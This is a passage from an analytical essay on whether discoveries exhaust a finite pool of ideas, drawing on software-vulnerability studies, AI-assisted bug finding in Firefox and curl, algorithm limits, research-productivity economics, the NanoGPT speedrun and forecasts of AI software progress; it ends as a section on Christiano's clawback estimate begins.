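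Arbesman models the pace of discovery as effort multiplied by ease, and the formula fits the history of mammal discoveries well. But the fit is weak evidence of a ceiling, because the formula assumes that effort levels off while ease keeps halving. It therefore predicts that the pace of discovery will fall toward zero, whatever data it is fitted to.

Chemists have a better reason than slowing progress to think that part of their stock of discoveries is exhausted. An element's atomic number is a whole number, and they have found an element for every number from 1 (hydrogen) to 92 (uranium), so no others can exist in between. Anatomists, similarly, have searched the human body so thoroughly that they have found no major organ since the parathyroid gland, which Ivar Sandström discovered in 1880. Scientists were less accurate when they relied on their sense of how much was left. Arbesman recalls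 that at the end of the nineteenth century, many thought science as a whole was nearly complete.

### Does finding software flaws use them up?

Whether people can use up the security flaws in a program matters for policy. If they can, every flaw that a well-meaning researcher reports leaves fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested whether people can use up flaws, using a public database of them as it stood in May 2003.

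The test depends on how quickly the flow of reports declines. Suppose researchers are finding flaws in a program at a rate of 30 a year. The program might contain 100 flaws, each with a discovery rate of 0.3 a year, or 10,000 flaws, each with a rate of 0.003. In the first case the flow falls by about a quarter within a year. In the second it falls by 0.3 percent, too little to notice. A steady flow therefore suggests that the stock is too large to use up. It also suggests that attackers would probably never have found the particular flaw a researcher reports, so reporting it would do little good.

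Rescorla found no reliable decline in the rate at which flaws were discovered in any of the four operating systems he studied, which included Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. But the data were too noisy to show that the rate was constant. For Solaris, the best estimate was that the rate would fall to 37 percent of its starting value in about twelve years, with a standard error of almost nine years.

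Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, did find a decline. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, and traced each flaw to the version that introduced it. People reported 140 flaws between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of them were already in the first version studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The other 53 flaws came in with later code, which added to the pool while the original flaws were being depleted.

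Ozment and Schechter estimate that people had found 68 percent of the original flaws by the end, which implies a total of about 129. That total is less certain than the decline in discoveries. Of the seven formulas they tried, only Musa's logarithmic model fitted the data acceptably, and under the standard form of that model, discoveries keep slowing forever but the total never reaches a limit. They estimate that researchers found an original flaw every 20 days at the start and every 42 days at the end. If the model's curve continues from there, the total passes 129 within about five years and keeps rising. So although a finite stock implies that the rate of discovery will eventually fall, Rescorla's criterion doesn't work in reverse, because the rate can also fall when the stock isn't finite.

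People may also have lost interest in the old code. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were searching, how long they spent or how skilled they were, so they could not tell whether fewer flaws remained or less effort went into finding them. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* Both programs became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

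### What AI found in audited code

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, fixed between 17 and 31 security flaws a month in 2025, according to a chart that Willison reproduces. Its engineers then began using AI models to search for flaws. In April 2026 they fixed 423, more than in all of 2025.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found 271 of the 423 flaws in its first evaluation, and that Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Some of the flaws AI found were 15 or 20 years old. At least one was in code that people inside and outside Mozilla had already fuzzed extensively, meaning they had run it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

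These finds do not contradict Shi and colleagues. Firefox may well have been running short of flaws that people and fuzzers could find with reasonable effort. But the low, steady rate of discovery in 2025 was weak evidence of how many flaws a better searcher would find. By Rescorla's reasoning, the steadiness even suggested that many remained, or that new code kept adding more.

Better methods had a similar effect on Linux. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* reports that an Arizona State University team found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models. The team found about 600 after improving the models' workflow, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known flaws. Old discoveries thus made new ones easier to find, which is the "standing on shoulders" effect. They did so without adding flaws to the kernel, where the pool of flaws may well be fixed.

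In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla nevertheless concludes that "the defects are finite" and that engineers will be able to find them all. It argues that the models had found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. It also doubts that future models will uncover whole new kinds of flaw, because engineers design a browser in modules so that people can understand it. The defects in any program that nobody changes are finite, but the claim that engineers will find them all is a forecast about models that do not exist yet. Two weeks later, Mozilla said it had not yet found all the defects. It also warns that if AI writes more of the code, flaws could multiply as fast as AI finds them.

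Mozilla also describes a single change that made many separate repairs unnecessary. Researchers had repeatedly escaped one of the browser's protective barriers by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which objects in a web page's code inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default. In later logs, the AI models tried this route many times and failed. An early idea of this kind shrinks the pool by making a group of smaller improvements unnecessary.

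The more often two searchers find the same flaws, the fewer are probably left in the pool. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared a fuzzer with an AI system on the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Over six months the AI system found 45 flaws and the fuzzer 37, with an overlap of 25 percent. Because that comparison tends to understate the overlap, Groß also ran experiments on flaws reported since 2023, which put it at about 60 percent. Even the lower figure doesn't prove that the pool is nearly full, because each tool can find some flaws that the other cannot. It does show that a pool can look emptier to one searcher than to another.

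Curl, a program for transferring data that is built into billions of devices, is the clearest example of why a period with few discoveries is weak evidence of depletion. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that Mythos had found one flaw in it. According to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, the news prompted many others to search for flaws, and a later release fixed a record 18. Stenberg (2026) reports that the October release fixed 22, including the first since 2023 that the project rated as high severity. By then, curl had been through years of outside audits.

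In November an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 more reports. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November, only five were confirmed vulnerabilities, and almost all the rest were ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, adds that somebody else would probably have found the same problems if the project had not asked for the scan, because so many people now have capable AI tools. As long as that is true, these problems are easy ideas in the sense of the fixed-pool model, and finding one early gives only a brief lead.

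Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) proposes a better test than counting reports. If the tools have found nearly all the old flaws, the ones they find next should be recent, so the average age of newly found flaws should fall towards zero. This test separates the existing stock of flaws from those added by new code. When Stenberg applied it to curl in April 2026, the average age of reported flaws had not begun to fall, and neither had the number of bugs fixed. Six months later, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg still saw no end to the reports.

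### Proven and assumed limits on algorithms

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a better method doesn't exist. Any method that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time needs about 18.5 million comparisons, in the worst case, to sort a million items. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, needs at most about 19 million, so no future comparison method can reduce that number by more than about 3 percent. The proof covers only methods that work by comparing items, so a program that sorts numbers by looking at their digits can do better.

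A lack of progress is much weaker evidence of depletion than a proof that no better method exists. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the methods for solving one problem. About half had improved little or not at all. In some of these families the first method may already have been the best possible, and in others nobody may yet have found the better one. Nobody can tell which is the case for a given family until someone proves a limit or beats the old method.

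Many supposed limits on algorithms were of a third kind, with a valid proof that rested on an unproven assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its stronger version were among the most widely used assumptions. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, so adding some fixed number of variables doubles the work, however large the problem already is.

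One limit that depends on the stronger version, SETH, applies to edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another. The standard method takes four times as long when the texts are twice as long. In *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)* (2015), Backurs and Indyk proved that no method can do substantially better if SETH is true.

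The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, with a proof that a computer can check. Anthropic published another refutation, based on an algorithm that one of its Claude models had found ten days earlier without human input. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is also false, because it implies the weaker one.

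The refutation removed computer scientists' reason for thinking they had reached the ceiling for some problems, including edit distance. The ceilings themselves are mathematical facts and did not change. There may still be no faster method for edit distance, but proving that would now require a different argument. The limit on sorting by comparison is unaffected because its proof never used the hypothesis.

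Researchers who believe that nothing better exists have little reason to look for it, so a field can also stop at an assumed limit, as in the earlier cases where people give up before the pool is empty. If that happened with any of these problems, the discovery of October 2026 can raise the level that progress on them eventually reaches without adding any ideas to the pool.

### How much research it takes to keep growing

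For most fields, economists ask how much research it takes to keep progress going, because there is neither a list of what is left to find nor a proof about it. Bloom and colleagues divide a technology's yearly percentage growth by the effective number of researchers working on it. As Clancy explains in an evidence review for the OECD, they calculate this number by dividing total research spending by a scientist's wage, so spending on equipment counts as well as spending on staff.

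The magazine Asterisk summarises their main results.

| What they measured | Growth | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Density of transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | steady, about 35% a year | 18-fold |
| Yields of major US crops, 1969–2009 | steady, about 1.5% a year | 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop |
| Productivity of the US economy since the 1930s | slower than before | 20-fold |

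For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year.

Ideas for improving each technology may get harder to find while people keep opening up new technologies, as Crawford argues, so Bloom and colleagues also tried broader measures. In medicine, they counted years of life saved, which should reflect each new wave of treatments from antibiotics onwards. They also looked at companies' sales, employment and stock market value, because companies can profit from any technology. On all these measures, further percentage gains took more and more research, and Clancy notes that other economists found the same for companies in China and Germany. New fields have evidently not opened fast enough to keep research productivity steady, though company figures also depend on much besides research.

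Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, but each researcher's absolute contribution to chip density has grown enormously. Density doubled about every two years, so it rose roughly three million-fold from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers rose only 18-fold. The average researcher in 2014 was therefore adding about 165,000 times as much density each year as the average researcher in 1971. This growth is why Jones's estimate of β, which measures how quickly percentage gains get harder, is only about 0.2 for chips.

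Maize is closer to the middle of the range. In Clancy's simplified example, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because yields went from about 100 bushels to about 150, the same gain fell from 1.5 percent a year to 1 percent, which is the pattern for a β of 1.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Klüppel and Knott found that American companies produce more new knowledge as the stock of existing knowledge grows. This seems to contradict Bloom and colleagues' result, but both findings are correct if β is between 0 and 1, because the two studies test different thresholds. Bloom and colleagues' result requires only a β above 0, while Klüppel and Knott would have found a decline only with a β above 1.

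The table shows the result each test would give if effort were constant and the standard equation held. The last row describes a fixed pool in which people find a constant share of the remaining improvement each year.

| | Percentage gain per researcher | Absolute gain per researcher | Is there a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | constant | rises | no |
| β = 0.2 | falls | rises | no |
| β = 1 | falls | constant | no |
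| β = 3 | falls | falls | no |
| Fixed pool | falls | falls | yes |

The third column is evidence against a fixed pool of this kind when absolute gains rise, as they did for chips. But when both kinds of gain fall, the last two rows are as hard to tell apart as in the earlier comparison over a century.

This reconciliation works better for chips than for the economy as a whole, where Jones's rough estimate of β is 3. There, the two studies probably differ because they measure different things. Klüppel and Knott compare companies and their own stocks of knowledge. A company that knows more can produce more than one that knows less, even while all of them draw on a shared pool of ideas that is running down. Klüppel and Knott also found that research productivity kept declining from year to year after they allowed for each company's knowledge and research staff, which they take as further evidence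 that something other than fishing out is the cause. But a shared pool that every company was draining could produce much the same decline, so this finding is consistent with either explanation.

### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to sell?

A more recent challenge is that the slowdown arises after ideas are discovered, when they are put to use. If seed companies breed better varieties but farmers don't plant them, yields stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues' method would record a fall in research productivity even though the research went well. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in April 2025) therefore counts patents instead of growth. It links patents to census records of American companies and compares them with each company's research spending.

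Asterisk reports that the average company's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by about 50 percent since 1977. The ratio varies so much that the rise may not be real, but it shows no sign of the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues' results would suggest. To check whether the newer patents are trivial, Fort and colleagues looked at breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Companies now produce about three times as many of these per dollar of research as they did in 1977.

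Companies whose patenting grows faster still tend to have faster productivity growth, but the part of their growth that patents don't account for has declined. The average patent's stock market value has also fallen. Asterisk attributes this to the market becoming worse at rewarding good companies. It cites Decker and colleagues, who found that the average company's productivity grows as fast as ever, while less productive companies have gained market share from more productive ones.

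This is a serious objection to using national productivity as evidence about ideas. Clancy had already noted in the OECD review that productivity growth can also slow because people spend more on services or move house less often. But the objection is weaker against the narrower cases. Transistor density measures what engineers managed to put on a chip, so weak competition does not easily explain why each doubling came to need 18 times as many researchers. Sluggish markets also do not explain the dramatic fall that Clancy reports in the number of new drugs discovered per dollar.

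Some signs of a slowdown come from science, where results do not have to be sold. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of Nobel Prizes in the sciences went to work published in the preceding 20 years, and the share is now closer to 50 percent. Researchers also cite recent papers less than they did in the 1960s. Each of these measures has flaws, and Clancy stresses that none of the studies in the review measures ideas directly. Patents don't measure ideas directly either. A count of patents, even of breakthrough ones, shows how many inventions there were and how much later inventors wrote about similar things, but not how much better each invention was than what came before.

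A steady ratio of patents to research spending could also be the net result of two opposite trends. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a forum post older than the challenge, argues that ideas do get harder to find but that people also get better at finding them, and that growth depends on the balance. In an extreme example, bug-hunting in 2026, reports per month soared even though every repair left one fewer old flaw to find. If better tools have been making up for a depleted pool of ideas, Fort and colleagues' figures could be right, and so could Bloom and colleagues' claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

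### From a slowdown to a ceiling

Falling research productivity does not by itself show that a ceiling exists, because it has at least three possible causes. The pool of ideas may be finite and running out. It may be unlimited but yield smaller percentage gains for the same effort, as with any β above 0. Or the pool may be as rich as ever while the institutions that search it get worse. Clancy lists several proposed explanations of the last kind, including that companies have withdrawn from basic science, the scientific workforce is ageing, and scientists chase citations because their careers depend on them.

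If institutions are at fault, an early idea also matters more, because it might otherwise have waited decades while nobody else was searching well.

Steady productivity doesn't rule out a ceiling either. Researchers who work through a fixed list, as in the earlier example, find ideas at a steady pace until the list runs out. They could not predict the end from a measure like Fort and colleagues' ratio of patents to spending.

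## Evidence from AI on depletion and on the height of the ceiling

In most AI research, the chips, the data and the goals all change while people search, so it is hard to tell whether ideas are running out. The NanoGPT speedrun keeps all three fixed. It is a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same collection of web text, and the clock stops when the model predicts unseen text to a set accuracy. Contestants may change almost anything else. Whoever beats the record publishes the code, and the next person starts from it.

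Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had cut the training time from 45 minutes to about three by January 2025, and then the record hardly moved for half a year. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a dozen optimisations they were already using by then, so the pool of ideas could easily have looked empty. Over the next three months they took off another 20 percent, often with ideas that nobody had published outside the contest. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) described a way to cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints looked up from short sequences of text.

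| Date | Best time | Speed relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 31 |
| October 2026, before the hints | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| October 2026, with the hints | 6.7 seconds | 403 |

Anyone who had declared a plateau at three minutes would have been wrong by a factor of about 27.

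### Copied ideas and invented ones

In April 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorted the first 77 records by where each record's main idea came from. Imported ideas came straight from a paper or a software library, adapted ones changed existing work substantially, and invented ones originated in the contest.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
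|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7-fold | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0-fold | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6-fold | 14% |

Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the optimiser Muon. A third of the later ones were.

So many imports could mean that researchers elsewhere keep refilling the pool, or that contestants were working through a list of known techniques. Which explanation fits depends on when each technique appeared. Several early records used methods that were already standard in leading models, such as a better way of encoding the position of each word. AI researchers had already discovered these ideas, so they were no longer in the pool for the field as a whole. The contest's first months therefore mostly measured how fast people can copy existing methods.

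Other imports were new and refilled the pool from outside. Record 12, for example, used FlexAttention, a programming tool that had just come out, and gained 30 percent. METR classified ideas by origin, not date, so nobody can yet divide the 6.7-fold gain between the two explanations.

Advances in the contest also added new ideas to the pool, at least a little. At least four of the later records Brunborg lists modify Muon or a variant of it, and each cut the time by between 0.3 and 1.4 percent. None of them would have been possible without Muon, but together they cut the time by less than 4 percent.

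In the fixed-pool model, an idea imported from a paper is an easy one. Any contestant who read the same paper could have used it, so using it a month early gives a lead of about a month. Muon is a better candidate for a hard idea. It is also the best-known idea from the contest to be used elsewhere, including by the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

METR also rated how obvious each idea was. The shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup, but deep ones appeared throughout, from Muon at record 3 to a new way of using pairs of words at record 62. This doesn't fit well with the view that people always find the easy ideas first, because then the deep ones would all come late.

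### The price of one percent

A steady flow of records could hide depletion if each one took more work than the last. In July 2026 METR estimated the labour behind the records, valuing it at $150 an hour. Each 1 percent cut in training time cost around $200 up to about record 19, and around $2,500, or 16 hours of work, after that.

The price then stayed flat while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the standard growth equation, this means a β of about 0. But the result depends on where the measurement starts. By METR's figures, the first $50,000 of labour made training about 15 times as fast, and the next $200,000 sped it up by only a further factor of 2.3. A single β fitted to both periods is about 1.9, far above the threshold of 1 at which even absolute gains shrink.

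The time needed for each 1 percent gain jumps at record 19 partly because the original researchers' work on imported ideas isn't counted. Imported ideas took about two hours per 1 percent, and invented ones took roughly eight times as long, but the two hours cover only the work done after the idea was imported. If METR had counted the original researchers' time, the hours for the early gains would be higher and the fitted β would be lower.

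The evidence that the price has stayed flat since then is weak. METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken them 142 hours and yielded 9.8 percent. For the other records, an AI model estimated the hours from the published code and discussion. The model's estimates agree poorly with what the contributors remembered. For example, one record took its author about 40 hours, but the model estimated seven. METR scaled all the estimates up by 58 percent to match the interviews, but with only six records to compare, the uncertainty in that correction alone means the price could be anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900.

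For β, the trend in hours per record matters more than the level. The AI model's estimates show no trend, but they track effort so loosely that they could easily miss one. They also leave out time not spent on any particular record. One of the two contributors reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over a year, almost a third of METR's total for everyone in the contest.

Both contributors said that a new record took them about as long as ever, because improvements in their tools and intuitions had offset a shrinking supply of ideas. If they are right, the pool is getting poorer, and a β near 0 reflects the balance between depletion and skill. METR doubts that the effort needed for a new record would stay constant over a wider range.

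A reader's comment under Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) presents a rival analysis that finds diminishing returns. It uses a statistical test to find where the trend in the records changes most sharply, which is at record 12, the one that adopted FlexAttention. Doubling the number of records cut the training time by about 43 percent before that point and by about 31 percent afterwards.

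On the later trend, the gain per record should keep shrinking. It should have averaged about 1.7 percent between records 21 and 46, and 0.9 percent between records 46 and 78. The published times give averages of 1.2 and 1.4 percent. So progress did slow down early in the contest, when the big imports ran out, but the gains did not go on shrinking as the fitted curve implies. (Records are also an awkward unit, because a contestant can submit several small changes together or one at a time.)

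### Stalls and a sudden jump

METR also had AI agents attempt the speedrun, starting from record 78, with up to $10,000 of computing per run. The two best were Opus 4.8, which cut the time by about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5, which cut it by about 1 percent. People would have achieved as much for $2,000 to $3,500. The agents then mostly adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely new combinations of the same few numbers.

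The apple-picking model predicts this stall, but the pool of ideas had not run out. By October, even before Brunborg's entry, the record had fallen by more than half.

The same thing happened on a separate track, where contestants try to reduce the number of training steps by changing only the optimiser and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 runs and beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared 18 models, the best of which reached 2,726 steps. By the page's scoring, that closed 81.7 percent of the gap to the human record, which implies that people had by then reached about 2,600 steps.

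Brunborg's jump is harder to fit into any steady trend. None of the records METR studied after the nineteenth had cut the time by more than 8 percent, and this single change cut it by 83 percent. At $2,500 per 1 percent, the same gain would have cost about $450,000, nearly twice METR's estimate for all the labour in the contest's first two years. METR measured that price over many small improvements, and it evidently did not apply to a very large one. Counting which words follow which is one of the oldest methods in language modelling, so the basic idea had been available from the start.

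This gain might be smaller in a bigger model, because a small model with little training may benefit from looked-up hints that a large one would not need.

### Forethought's estimate of the limit

The speedrun has a fixed target, so it measures how little computing power people need to train a model that reaches it. It cannot measure how good a model people can train with a fixed amount of computing power, and the ceiling on AI depends on that.

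Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to estimate this ceiling. It defines "effective limits" as the point at which better software could no longer get more out of a given amount of computing power. Such a point must exist, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. The paper estimates how much further software could improve, starting from a future AI system that can do all the research involved in improving AI.

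A human lifetime of learning takes very roughly 10^24 operations. If training the AI system takes 10^28, the system learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Because both numbers are uncertain, Forethought widens the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

The next step is to guess how far human learning itself falls short of the limit.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
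|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| Only relevant data | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300-fold |
| No biological constraints on the network | 3 to 100-fold |
| Combining what makes some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10-fold |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30-fold |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10-fold |

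Multiplying all the low guesses gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14. Forethought reduces the 14 to 10, partly because some of these gains may overlap. Adding the gap between the AI system and human learning gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. At the recent rate of progress, which includes the growth in computing power, gains of that size would take 6 to 16 years.

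The first row is the largest source of uncertainty. It comes from applying the Chinchilla rule for language models to the brain, which has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data if each second of life counts as one. Under the rule, the brain would need two million times as much data. But the rule may not apply to brains, and a second of sight and hearing could reasonably count as much more than one piece of data, which would make the gain smaller.

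Combining all the lowest guesses, and then all the highest, also exaggerates the spread if the guesses are independent. If they are, and every value in each range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the seven gains would total about 6 to 12 orders of magnitude 95 percent of the time, before any allowance for overlap. But the guesses are probably not independent, since the same people made all of them by similar reasoning. Forethought calls this parameter a massive remaining uncertainty and notes that nobody has documented past gains in training efficiency close to this size.

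### What depends on that estimate

In Forethought's model, the distance to the ceiling affects the results long before software gets near it. The model holds computing power constant and lets AI systems improve the software they run on. Its main parameter is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Progress speeds up while this number is above 1 and slows down once it is below 1.

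In the central case, it starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with each doubling of software, reaching zero at the ceiling. It therefore drops below 1 after a sixth of those doublings.

| Distance to the ceiling | Improvement before progress begins to slow |
|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 10-fold |
| 11 orders of magnitude | about 70-fold |
| 16 orders of magnitude | about 460-fold |

The equal steps are an assumption, and Forethought says they could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If returns stayed high until just below the ceiling, progress would speed up for much longer. The ceiling is also an assumption, which Forethought added by hand because the underlying growth equation has none.

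Its two headline results depend on the distance to different degrees. It puts the chance of more than three years of progress within one year at about 60 percent, and every distance in the range allows that. It puts the chance of more than ten years of progress within one year at about 20 percent. The simulations treat all distances between 6 and 16 years as equally likely, so in 40 percent of them the distance is less than 10 years, which rules out the ten-year outcome whatever the other parameters are.

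Forethought also lists a form of depletion that its main model leaves out. AI systems will speed up research before they can do all of it, and these earlier systems will make some of the easiest improvements. Systems that can fully automate research would then start closer to the ceiling, with poorer returns, and their burst of progress would be smaller than the main model predicts. A variant of the model that includes the earlier systems gives broadly similar results.

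### Low ceilings inside a high one

A single figure for AI software obscures large differences in how much its parts can improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that uses half of a chip's capacity, which engineers can make at most twice as fast. Other parts have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again.

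Parts with low ceilings can also limit overall progress. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts the computing power that process needs by a factor of 100, training as a whole becomes 1.98 times as efficient. Another 100-fold cut raises the total gain to just under 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up and then stalls because of the part that nobody has improved.

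The value of an early idea then depends on when it arrives. Halving the cost of a process saves 25 percent of the total cost while the process accounts for 50 percent of that total, but only 0.5 percent once the process accounts for 1 percent.

Byrnes sorts past progress in language models in a similar way.

| Source of past gains | Estimated size | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the Transformer | very large, and larger at scale | one-off |
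| Chinchilla correction | important for large models | one-off |
| Other changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 | under 10-fold in all | about 30% a year so far |
| Optimisations for particular hardware | perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, 3-fold later on | a ceiling for each set-up |
| Better data | about 8-fold in one comparison | no estimate |

The last row compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving is the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from optimisations.

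The optimisations are unusual because their ceiling is low but their pool keeps refilling. A training run cannot use more than 100 percent of its chips' capacity. A reader who replied to Byrnes collected figures for large runs between 2019 and 2025 and found that all of them used between 30 and 55 percent. The share has stayed in that range despite constant work because each new generation of chips and each larger cluster brings new bottlenecks. An optimisation found early for one generation is therefore worth little after the company replaces its chips, just as an early idea in one batch does not affect when the next batch opens.

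Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering poor text out of the training data gives a one-time boost, while companies can keep producing new exercises for reinforcement learning, possibly with AI doing more of the work. Byrnes attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation can keep producing gains only as long as the largest models keep improving.

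Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, acknowledges that the estimates are rough. The first version of the essay estimated 3- to 5-fold for learning algorithms, which Byrnes raised to 10-fold after readers objected. One reader listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues, whose paper was Byrnes's main source, had not tested. A member of that team replied that the paper covered only the years up to mid-2023.

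The speedrun also challenges Byrnes's estimate. Its data and hardware are fixed, so the 403-fold gain comes only from learning algorithms and optimisations. Byrnes's guesses for these two factors in the nanochat comparison multiply to a 12.5-fold gain. The estimate could still be right for large models if most of the speedrun's tricks work only on small ones.

### Are returns falling towards a limit?

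Evidence from larger models comes mainly from comparing progress with the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast training has become more efficient and assume that research effort tripled every year. If doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress, each estimate implies a value of β.

| Estimated gain in efficiency per year | What it covers | Implied β |
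|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | main stage of training, small models | 2.7 |
| 2.5-fold | main stage of training, largest models | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | main stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | all stages | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | all stages | 0.5 |

If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, all these values should be lower. Every row implies that percentage gains are getting harder, so depletion is not in much doubt, but how fast it is happening is very unclear. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, so we can't tell whether the same effort now produces larger or smaller absolute gains than before. Since no value of β implies a ceiling, better estimates of β would still not show how high any ceiling is.

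In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a single measure of progress also mixes up efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI system does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Progress can keep speeding up without extra people or computing power only if both improve fast enough, because efficient AI labour is of little use if people still have to do the essential tasks, and a very capable system achieves little if there is only enough computing power to run a few copies.

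Efficiency and capability gains both have to overcome depletion. Tadepalli points out that researchers can find each idea only once, and that they have already used some of the easiest, such as removing duplicate text from the training data. In the central estimate, doubling cumulative research multiplies efficiency by about 2.1, barely more than the 2 needed to keep progress from slowing. This estimate is very uncertain, since the 95 percent range for the returns is 0.45 to 2.52 and the threshold is 1. Capability exceeds its threshold by more, with returns of 3.45. Both meet their thresholds in 49 percent of the simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent.

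Capability in this model works like a fixed pool, because the share of tasks that only people can do cannot fall below zero. Each doubling of research shrinks that share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the maximum research that unlimited AI labour could support about 11-fold, however small the share already is. A small remaining share of these tasks can therefore still hold back most of the progress.

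Efficiency has no upper limit in Tadepalli's model, so the estimates describe how quickly returns diminish but not where they end. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and never reaches full automation.

### From the speedrun to the largest models

Muon shows that an idea from the speedrun can work in models thousands of times larger, but one success is weak evidence that the other ideas will transfer. The contest's maintainer told METR that most of the AI agents' changes would be acceptable as entries but less useful for other models. The largest gains in AI may also depend on scale, in which case they would not show up in a small model.

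The contest records only successes, as METR notes, and leading companies publish neither their failures nor many of their successes. Outsiders therefore cannot do the same kind of accounting for the largest models. If a company's progress slowed, they could not easily tell whether it had run short of ideas, moved its researchers to other work or kept its best results secret.

The safety team's method from the first section falls outside most of these measurements. The speedrun times how long it takes to train a model to predict text well enough, and a method for following instructions is not meant to improve text prediction. Byrnes lists training on human feedback among the changes that efficiency figures don't capture. One reader disagreed, arguing that such training lets a much smaller model match a larger one without it, and so saves computing power like any other efficiency gain. On that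 view, training methods belong to the same pool of ideas as faster kernels and better optimisers. Nobody has yet counted how much of the supply of training methods people have used.

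## The dispute over whether speeding up AI now slows it later

The safety team that published its training method a year early could argue that companies would have made the same improvement anyway, so they now have less left to find, and dangerous AI systems may arrive hardly any sooner. Paul Christiano made a similar argument in 2023 and gave a numerical estimate. He had earlier led work at OpenAI on training language models from human feedback, which some safety researchers blamed for speeding up AI.

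Christiano's estimate was for language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day, half a day of that gain would be lost later, which is a clawback of 0.5. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9.

### From neglected improvements to half a day

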